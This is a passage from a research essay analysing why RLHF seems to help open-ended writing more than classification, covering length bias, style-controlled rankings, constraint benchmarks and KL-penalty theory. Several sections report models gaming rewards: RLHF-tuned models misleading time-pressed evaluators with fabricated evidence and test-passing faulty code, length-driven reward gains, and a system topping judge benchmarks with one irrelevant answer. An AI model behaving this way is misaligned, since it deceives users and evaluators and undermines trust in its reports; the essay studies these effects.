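Indirect human feedback is a weaker explanation for the results of the simplest experiments. Hewitt and colleagues got Llama to answer a wide range of requests by training it on math problems or applying three rules. An AI judge scored the results, but its scores weren't used to train the model. LIMA was trained almost entirely on text written by people, and people judged its responses. Its base model's training text also largely predates ChatGPT, so it probably contained few answers from models trained with RLHF. Indirect feedback may explain some of the polish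 of later models, but it doesn't explain their basic ability to follow instructions well.

LIMA would be even more informative if it had included a second version of its model, further trained with RLHF, with the same people judging both versions. The comparison would have measured how much human preferences added to 1,000 good demonstrations.

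## Whether preference scores measure instruction following

Most of the evidence that RLHF helps with open-ended generation comes from win rates, which measure the same kind of preferences that RLHF trains a model to satisfy. Classification scores don't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, so some of the apparent difference between the two kinds of task could come from how researchers score them. Judges reward length and confidence even when they have little to do with carrying out the request, and this inflates some win rates. But preference tuning also raises scores that don't involve a judge, so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

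### Longer answers

If judges favor longer answers, training can teach a model to score higher by writing more, but only on tasks where answer length varies. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of requests for a specific length, puts text classification, where the answer may be a one-word label, among the tasks whose output has a roughly constant length. Output length can vary widely in other tasks, including stories, poems and open-ended questions.

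Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's effect comes from length. They applied PPO to LLaMA-7B models that had already been through SFT, using three sets of preference data. They then sorted the responses into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

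$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here L is a target length. With a target of 120 tokens, any 90-token response scores 0.75, even if it is nonsense.

| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, PPO | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: long answers, human judgments | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
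| Stack: technical answers, readers' votes | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: conversations, automatic labels | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models trained on preferences. The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few of the SFT and PPO responses had similar lengths. The figure was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. Length mattered less on Stack, perhaps because the SFT answers were already near the maximum length.

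OpenAI models imitating human annotators judged the comparisons, so they may have been biased toward length too, but they didn't simply choose the longer answer. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although the picked responses were longer than those of the model trained on length alone. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well. On WebGPT, a version of PPO that rescaled the reward produced answers averaging only 128 tokens and still won 49% of comparisons with the standard version, so most of the extra length there was unnecessary.

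The result casts the most doubt on the reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that length gave responses no advantage, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Larger reward models with better data may learn more than this. But the experiments show that a gain of 8 to 13 points over an even split, with a small model and an AI judge, isn't enough to establish that a model learned what people wanted.

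### Rankings that control for length and style

AlpacaEval's original win rates were easy to raise by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared a version of GPT-4 against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 64.3% when they asked it to answer with as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. For each model, they fit the judge's preferences with a logistic regression:

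$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the model and its baseline. The second is the effect of the length difference Δlen, which is divided by its standard deviation s. The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. The last part allows for instructions that are harder for one model than the other. Setting Δlen to zero removes the length term, and averaging the result over the 805 instructions gives the corrected win rate. After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

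The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model trained with DPO fell eight places, from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues report that the biggest falls were among open models that had been through RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the bias, though the Mistral model kept most of its score.

People show a similar bias. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website enter a request and vote on answers from two anonymous models. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site, added the answers' differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression behind its rankings. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After this adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to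 10th. Half of the 20 models listed moved by two places or fewer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

These corrections, such as controlling for length, can hide real differences in quality. As LMSYS acknowledge, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better. The rankings also compare finished models from different developers, most of which had probably been through some preference tuning, so they show that style affects votes but not how much of the improvement from SFT to RLHF comes from style.

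### Confident errors

Length is easy to measure and correct for, but it is much harder to correct for how well an answer persuades people that it is right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for overall quality, and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the source lowered it much less.

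The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and checked a sample of the output themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this may also be because good texts sound more confident.

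Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. This only hints that RLHF made it more assertive, because they had no pre-RLHF version to compare it with.

A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared 7B models before and after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained the models with SFT and then PPO on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and knew the correct answers.

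| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

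Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions. The tuned models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

This is the most direct evidence that the choice of measure can create a gain. Researchers normally score fixed-answer tasks, such as choosing between two answers, by accuracy, which would show almost no effect from RLHF here. Scoring the same responses by approval, as researchers usually do with open-ended writing, would show a clear improvement.

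The evaluators had little time to read a long passage. The programming reward used no human judgments. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning.

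AI judges can be lenient about facts too. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the responses of a DPO-trained model and had an AI judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each response cut the model's score by 13%. Compressing the responses without removing factual claims cut it by 63%, and making them sarcastic cut it by 96%.

### Constraint checks and preferences compared

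*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which uses no judges. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a short program can verify, such as writing at least a given number of words, using no commas or answering in a particular language. A response passes a prompt only if it follows all of that prompt's verifiable instructions. A separate score counts each instruction individually.

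The program doesn't check the quality of the response. A two-paragraph weather report would pass the check for a bear story limited to two paragraphs. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model trained on constraints was asked to solve a pricing problem and include certain words, but it repeated the words in bold without addressing the problem.

AI judges can fail just as badly. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a system got top scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. A system can therefore score highly on either kind of test while ignoring the user's request.

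The two kinds of score sometimes move together and sometimes apart. Pyatkin and colleagues give both for the same 8B model, Tülu 3, after different training:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO, then training on constraints | 92.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a preference-trained reward model added | 86.1 | 31.6 |

DPO raised both the AlpacaEval and IFEval scores, so its benefit isn't limited to pleasing a judge. The AlpacaEval gain is larger even after allowing for the different starting points. DPO multiplied the odds of winning a comparison by about 3.6 and the odds of passing an IFEval prompt by about 1.6. Training on constraints then raised one score by 11 points and lowered the other by 12, so a developer who looked at only one score would misjudge that stage.

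Part of the conflict depends on whether the judge can see the user's constraints. In a related test, GPT-4.1 rated responses without seeing them, and it gave lower ratings to the model trained on constraints. For example, a recipe that never repeats a word will look strange to a judge who doesn't know the user asked for that.

Comparisons of many different models suggest much closer agreement. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking of 23 models, which is based on people's votes. IFEval, which checks things like commas and word counts, had a rank correlation of 0.919 with that ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The best-known benchmarks that use AI judges were lower, with 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

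But stronger models do better on almost any test, so correlations will be high in a group of models that ranges from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters. Among the ten models ranked highest in the Arena, the correlation between published IFEval and Arena scores is only about 0.4. *IFMTBench* (2026), which tests instructions about translation, reports a similar drop in its correlation with IFEval, from 0.92 across 15 models to 0.65 among the best eight.

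Comparing SFT with RLHF means comparing two versions of one model, which is much more like comparing the top ten with each other. Feuer and colleagues, who worked mostly with versions of Llama 3 8B, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of instruction following. Changes to SFT can also improve one measure without improving the other. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, a 2026 study of data selection, training on smaller, better-chosen sets of examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality but not for IFEval, where the full dataset did best.

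A rubric, or list of criteria for a good answer, is a possible compromise. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI judges using one didn't give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from their own model family. But rubric scores may not predict preferences. In *CriterAlign* (2026), scoring two pieces of code separately against a rubric matched people's choice between them only about half the time. Comparing the two pieces directly on each criterion raised agreement to 61.8%.

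People aren't perfect at checking constraints either. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that human checkers had an F1 score of 0.923 on constraints that a response had met and 0.744 on those it had broken. Broken constraints were only about a quarter of the total, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. Still, people who are only choosing the answer they prefer probably miss more broken constraints than people who are looking for them.

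### Correct answers marked wrong

Fixed-answer benchmarks can make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. Exact-match scoring accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer. If the reference answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris", the response "The capital is Paris" gets no credit. Word-overlap scores such as F1 and BLEU also penalize correct answers for their wording, though less severely, and this may explain part of OpenAI's performance losses in reading comprehension and translation.

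Exact-match scoring can make an improvement look like a decline, because it marks a correct answer wrong when the model puts it in a sentence. Suppose an SFT model answers 60% of questions correctly and always gives the answer alone. After RLHF, it answers 70% correctly but puts half of its correct answers in a sentence. Its exact-match score falls from 60% to 35%.

Adding references helps only up to a point, because nobody can list every acceptable answer to an open request. The references may also be worse than the responses. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred the models' texts to the datasets' reference texts.

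IFEval shows the problem on a small scale. A model that has to end an email with a particular sentence fails the strict check if it puts the sentence in bold. The benchmark therefore also has a loose score, which repeats the check after removing asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is") or the last line. GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts under the strict score and 79.3% under the loose one, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 passed 43.1% and 47.0%. The loose score can also be wrong, since cutting a line can bring an overlong answer under its limit. But Liu and colleagues found that it correlated better with people's votes (0.919) than the strict score did (0.880).

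A conversational answer can sometimes do harm, though. If someone asks for only a label because another program will read it, a reply that begins with "Sure!" doesn't follow the instruction.

### When style is part of the request

Defenders of win rates can reply that style is often part of what people want. As LMSYS put it, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." Users sometimes ask for a style outright. For example, *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints taken from real conversations, includes one that requires all responses to be snarky. A judge who penalizes sarcasm in ordinary answers would be wrong to do so there. *SEQUOR* excludes requests such as "Write a creative response" because judges might disagree about whether a response meets them. Preferences may be the only practical way to score such requests.

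A longer answer can also be a real improvement. If a model has had SFT on demonstrations as short as InstructGPT's and then learns to write a full bear story, it has become better at following the request. Hosking's study offers some evidence that RLHF helps with style requests. When told to be assertive or cautious, Llama 2 Chat changed its tone more than the other models, though the quality of its answers also fell more.

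The reply justifies matching style to the request, but not making every answer longer and more confident. Some readers may have liked the extra detail in text-davinci-003's long one-sentence summaries, but those summaries were worse for a user who wanted brevity. Researchers could test whether a model follows instructions about length by asking each question twice, once for a brief answer and once for a detailed one, and checking that the brief answer is shorter.

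### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison across types of task would give the same requests to an SFT model and a copy that has also had preference tuning. The requests would cover classification, factual questions, summaries, stories and explicit constraints. Evaluators with enough time and access to the facts would then judge whether each response did what the user asked, ignoring its phrasing unless the request specified one. The share of requests satisfied would measure classification and story writing on the same scale, which accuracy and win rates don't.

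The researchers would also collect blind preferences for every task, including classification, where both models could give a label and a short explanation. If preferences shifted equally on classification and stories but the share of requests satisfied rose only on stories, RLHF would have made the classification answers more appealing without making them more useful. If the share of requests satisfied rose equally on both, the usual contrast between the two types of task would come largely from how they are measured.

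A third model, trained from the same SFT model with a reward based only on length, would show how much of the gain requires learning from preferences. The evaluators should be different people from those whose preferences trained the reward model. Each type of task would need several hundred prompts, since even 400 comparisons give a margin of error of about 5 points.

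## Theoretical reasons why the gain should depend on the task

Theory gives some reason to expect RLHF to help more with stories than with one-word labels, even if researchers could measure both perfectly. RLHF makes some of a model's possible responses more likely and others less likely, so it can help more when those responses vary in quality. It should also help most when people can recognize a good response more easily than they can write one. A third argument, that small errors build up over long outputs, has less support. None of these arguments predicts OpenAI's results on entailment, which improved under PPO, or on translation, which got worse.

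### How the KL penalty limits the change

RLHF maximizes the average reward r minus the KL penalty, which has a coefficient of β. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the response probabilities π(y | x) that do this best for a prompt x. Dividing the whole quantity by −β turns it into something to minimize. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then combines the reward and the penalty:

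$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π\*.

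So the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). RLHF therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first response's reward minus the second's. PPO only approximates this ideal, and the extra term in PPO-ptx changes it.

Suppose an SFT model labels a positive film review "positive" with probability 70% and "negative" with probability 30%. The odds of the correct label are 2.33 to 1. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1 in favor of the correct label, RLHF multiplies these odds by 2.72, which raises them to 6.34 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If the reward model instead gives the wrong label the higher reward by the same gap, the odds fall to 0.86 to 1, a probability of about 46%.

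With two possible outputs, RLHF can only move probability from one to the other. Whether this helps depends mainly on whether the reward model is more accurate than the language model. Suppose the language model gives one label 70% probability and the other 30% on every review, and we always take the more probable label. With β = 1, a reward gap below 0.85 between the two labels never changes which one we take, so accuracy stays the same. With a larger gap, we always take the label with the higher reward, so accuracy equals the reward model's.

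RLHF can help without adding any knowledge if the language model samples its answers at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the model gives one of two labels a 70% probability, and that label is right 70% of the time. Sampling then gives the correct answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). RLHF with a reward model that scores the more probable label 1 point higher raises this to 65%. Always choosing the more probable label would give 70% without RLHF.

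### Why variety among the responses matters

The formula also implies that RLHF can raise the average reward only if the SFT model's responses earn different rewards. When the differences are small compared with β, the average reward rises by approximately the variance of the rewards across those responses, divided by β. If the model chooses between two labels whose rewards differ by one point, the variance is 0.21 for a 70 to 30 split, but only about 0.01 for a 99 to 1 split. RLHF therefore improves the average reward very little when the SFT model almost always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

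A recent experiment on a task with fixed answers fits this. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 synthetic problems in which a model diagnoses why a training run failed and a program grades the answer. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785. In the main experiment, 60 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT added only 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On problems unlike the training data, reinforcement learning added 0.33 points.

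Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample the model produced. GRPO trains the model by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so identical errors probably gave it little to learn from. The reward came from a program that had the correct answers, so inaccurate scoring can't explain the small gain. However, the run was short, at 60 steps, and the result might be different on a task that SFT doesn't come so close to solving.

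A request for a bear story is very different. If a model writes 16 stories, it will probably produce 16 distinct candidates, and a judge can choose among them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI judges, gives a formula for the benefit of picking the candidate with the highest score:

$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max_N]$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and E[max_N] is how far the best of N candidates is above the mean on average, in standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed, E[max_N] is 0.56 for 2 stories and 1.77 for 16. Choosing with a judge whose correlation is only 0.5 would still raise expected quality by 0.28 standard deviations with 2 stories and 0.88 with 16.

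Sixteen attempts at a two-way classification contain at most two different answers. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, all 16 attempts will be wrong 85% of the time, and even a perfect judge will then have no correct answer to choose. Like RLHF, picking the best of several candidates shifts the output toward responses that score well, though the two methods differ.

Greater variety also gives the model more ways to exploit a flawed reward model. For example, a model writing a story has more ways to earn a high reward without satisfying the request than a model classifying text does. The same paper cites experiments in which the reward kept rising during training while the true quality of the responses peaked and then fell.

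### Judging and producing

If RLHF is valuable because judging an output is easier than producing one, it should help more with writing stories than with classification. Judging a story is easier than writing one. But to decide whether "positive" is the right label for a film review, a person has to read the review and work out its sentiment, which is nearly all the work of labeling it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Mind the Gap*. They had a model produce many answers, had a model score them, and gave more weight to the answers with higher scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

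$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

Here f is the model that produces the answers, g is the model that scores them, J is the average true quality, û_g is g's score, and w turns the score into a weight. With w = exp(score/β), the reweighted answers follow the same formula as the RLHF optimum above. In most of their experiments, Song and colleagues used a simpler rule that kept only answers scoring above a threshold.

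One study had base models judge their own answers, then measured how much filtering by those judgments improved accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gain was below 1 percentage point for every Qwen2 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that doesn't know who built a monument usually can't tell whether its guess is right either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the 72B model solved 8.8% and gained another 17 points by filtering its answers. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a Sudoku grid reliably. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the gain depends on whether the model judging the answers can check them.

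Even on factual questions, a model can be better at recognizing the answer than recalling it at some stages of training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. A judge might therefore help with a factual question if the model has only half learned the answer.

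Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic ones, as in judging prose. Stories mostly involve aesthetic gaps, which are the hardest to measure. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from tasks without checkable answers. It used comparisons between pairs of responses as the reward, and the trained model's win rate over its base model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. The paper attributes this rise to the gap growing with model size, but larger models could also learn more from the same training.

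Explicit constraints are usually easy to check, so by the judging argument, reinforcement learning should help here if the reward comes from a reliable checker. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20B model as the checker beat SFT on the outputs of a 120B model on every benchmark, including IFEval. SFT also lowered the mathematics scores, so some of the advantage may have come from avoiding that damage. Preference tuning should help less, because the judge in the Apertus experiments was poor at checking precise instructions.

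These studies mostly measure how well models judge, but human labelers may also know facts that the model doesn't. A labeler's rankings could then improve the model's answers even if she finds judging as hard as answering. A written answer from her would convey the same facts more directly, though, so this isn't a reason to prefer RLHF to SFT.

### Closing the gap in an experiment

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested the judging argument by changing a task so that the gap should disappear if the argument is right. Preference tuning usually works better in practice with a separate reward model. This is puzzling because a reward model learns from the preference data, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data do. The researchers also proved that, under idealized conditions, RLHF and DPO lead to the same model if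 reward models and language models can express the same set of preferences.

To study the difference, they trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared two ways of using the same human preferences:

- **Ordinary DPO** trained the SFT model directly on about 93,000 pairs of summaries.
- **Online DPO** first trained a reward model on those pairs. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the best and worst.

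The researchers used DPO both times, so a difference between training algorithms such as DPO and PPO couldn't affect the result. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The advantage was about the same when they used only part of the preference data.

Summarization experiments gave evidence against several simpler explanations for the gain. Both methods used the same number of training steps, and nearly tripling the number of training examples for online DPO barely helped. A much smaller reward model was about as good at picking the best summary as one the size of the language model, which suggests that judging summaries well is fairly simple to learn.

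Swamy and colleagues propose that training first finds a simple rule for judging summaries and then looks only for language models that do well by that rule. This narrows the search, whereas ordinary DPO has to learn how to write good summaries directly from the pairs. If they are right, the advantage should vanish on tasks where judging is as complex as writing. They tried two:

| Task | Why judging should be no easier | Advantage of online DPO |
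|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | Judging should be easier here | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | There is very little writing to plan | About 1 point |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | A judge needs the reference summary, and a model that had it could copy it | None |

ROUGE-L counts how many words of the reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Another round of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't reached their limit on this task.

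The two-word result is especially relevant because a two-word summary is almost as short as a label. But shorter summaries also allow less variety in responses and leave fewer places for errors to build up. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by these effects, because those summaries were of normal length. Together, the two results support the judging argument better than either does alone.

But these experiments used small models and a single kind of task, and GPT-4o rather than people supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries. More importantly, both methods learned from preferences after SFT, so the experiments show when a reward model and fresh samples add something to ordinary DPO, but they don't measure how much RLHF adds to SFT. Training on preferences might improve two-word summaries a great deal, with ordinary DPO achieving nearly all of that improvement.

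*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes a related part of the explanation. A model trained with DPO can also judge responses, by comparing how much training has raised the probability of each. The paper shows that such a judge doesn't have to learn to write good responses in order to recognize them, contrary to one explanation of why these judges are usually less accurate than separate reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a 1B model this way to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It picked the valid route 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce a single one.

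This is possible because judging depends on relative changes in an answer's probability. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a million to three in a million may be enough to rank it above a wrong answer, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues argue that these judges do worse because they rely too heavily on particular words, so rewarding one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase. Their result weakens Swamy's explanation of why separate reward models are more accurate, but it doesn't explain why online DPO lost its advantage on the two altered tasks.

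### Errors that build up

Sun's argument for RLHF also predicts that it will add almost nothing to one-word answers and more as answers get longer. He takes his two bounds on the number of mistakes from a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. Over T steps with an error rate of ε, the bound grows with T²ε for copying alone and with Tε for practice. For a one-token label, T is 1 and the two bounds are equal. For a 200-token story with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 40 for copying alone and 0.2 for practice.

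Practice is unusually easy to arrange for a language model because its next input is the text so far plus the token it chose, whereas a robot has to move to find out where a mistake leads. The idea that SFT suffers from compounding errors is still common, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat it in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*.

The T² bound describes the worst case, however, and SFT may usually do much better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that when a learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, its shortfall compared with the expert need not grow with output length. The result requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range regardless of output length, and that the complexity of what the model has to learn stay limited. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert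 during practice gives no advantage.

Foster and colleagues' main analysis also assumes that the model can match the expert exactly, which is doubtful when the experts are 40 people with different writing styles. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. Results for generated text were similar but, in their words, "more nuanced". They still expect practice to help in some real applications, for reasons that the usual theory doesn't capture.

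Swamy and colleagues also object that a language model can't erase a token it has already written, whereas a robot benefits from practice because it can learn to recover from its mistakes. This matters less for models that reason at length, since they can correct a mistake in later text.

Errors do build up in some models that generate long sequences. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes a model that generates streams of market messages. Over 500 messages, the difference between its output and real data grew to 3.1 times its initial size. Training with a critic that scored whole sequences reduced the accumulated difference by 26%, while more training on real examples didn't reduce it. This fits Sun's argument, but market messages are very different from answers to instructions, and the training didn't involve human preferences.

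### Results that don't fit

All three arguments imply that entailment should have gained little from RLHF, because the model only chooses between two labels, and that translation should have gained more, because the model writes whole sentences and can choose among many wordings. But in OpenAI's largest model trained with PPO, entailment gained more than translation when the prompt contained no worked examples.

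One reason may be that the formula for the optimum applies only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained on customers' requests and then tested the model on public datasets. The change on those datasets depends on how the training generalizes, which the formula does not predict.

A shift in the balance between labels could explain the gain on entailment. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", but the model leans toward "yes". Training then gives "no" the same bonus on every question, a reward gap of 1 with β = 1:

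| Correct answer | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 60% |
| No | 60% | 36% |

Before training, the model always assigns "yes" the higher probability, so it gets half the questions right. After training, it gets them all right, even though the reward model had no information about any individual question. The model already separated the two kinds of question, and training only moved the threshold between "yes" and "no". RLHF can therefore improve classification even if the reward model is no better at the task than the model being trained.

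The conjecture that this happened on entailment fits the finding that the SFT model nearly caught up once the prompt contained worked examples, which could have corrected the same bias. Counting how often each model answered "yes" would help to test the conjecture.

Better formatting is a more established source of gains, but only on tasks where the model writes its answer. Song and colleagues trained models on the models' own filtered solutions to mathematics problems, and two models improved by more than the filtering could account for. The extra gain came from putting the answer in the required format. Better formatting can't explain the entailment result, because OpenAI's program compared the probabilities of the labels and didn't use a written reply.

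The ROUGE-L experiment suggests why the translation score didn't rise, but not why it fell. Like ROUGE-L, BLEU rewards overlap with a reference text that the model isn't given, so a general sense of what makes a good translation may not raise the score.

Another conjecture is that the fall came from poor coverage in the preference data. OpenAI's customers wrote mostly in English and asked mainly for text and ideas, so the reward model had little data on what makes a good translation. It may have learned to prefer fuller or freer answers from other requests and applied that preference to translations, and PPO would then have strengthened it. The partial recovery with PPO-ptx is consistent with this, since the added pretraining text covered more kinds of writing.

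Coverage in the preference data can't be the whole explanation, because entailment questions were probably rare there too, and scores on those rose. Researchers could test its role by adding several thousand ranked translations to the preference data and repeating PPO from the same SFT model. They would need bilingual readers' judgments as well as BLEU scores, because the translations could improve while moving further from the reference wording.
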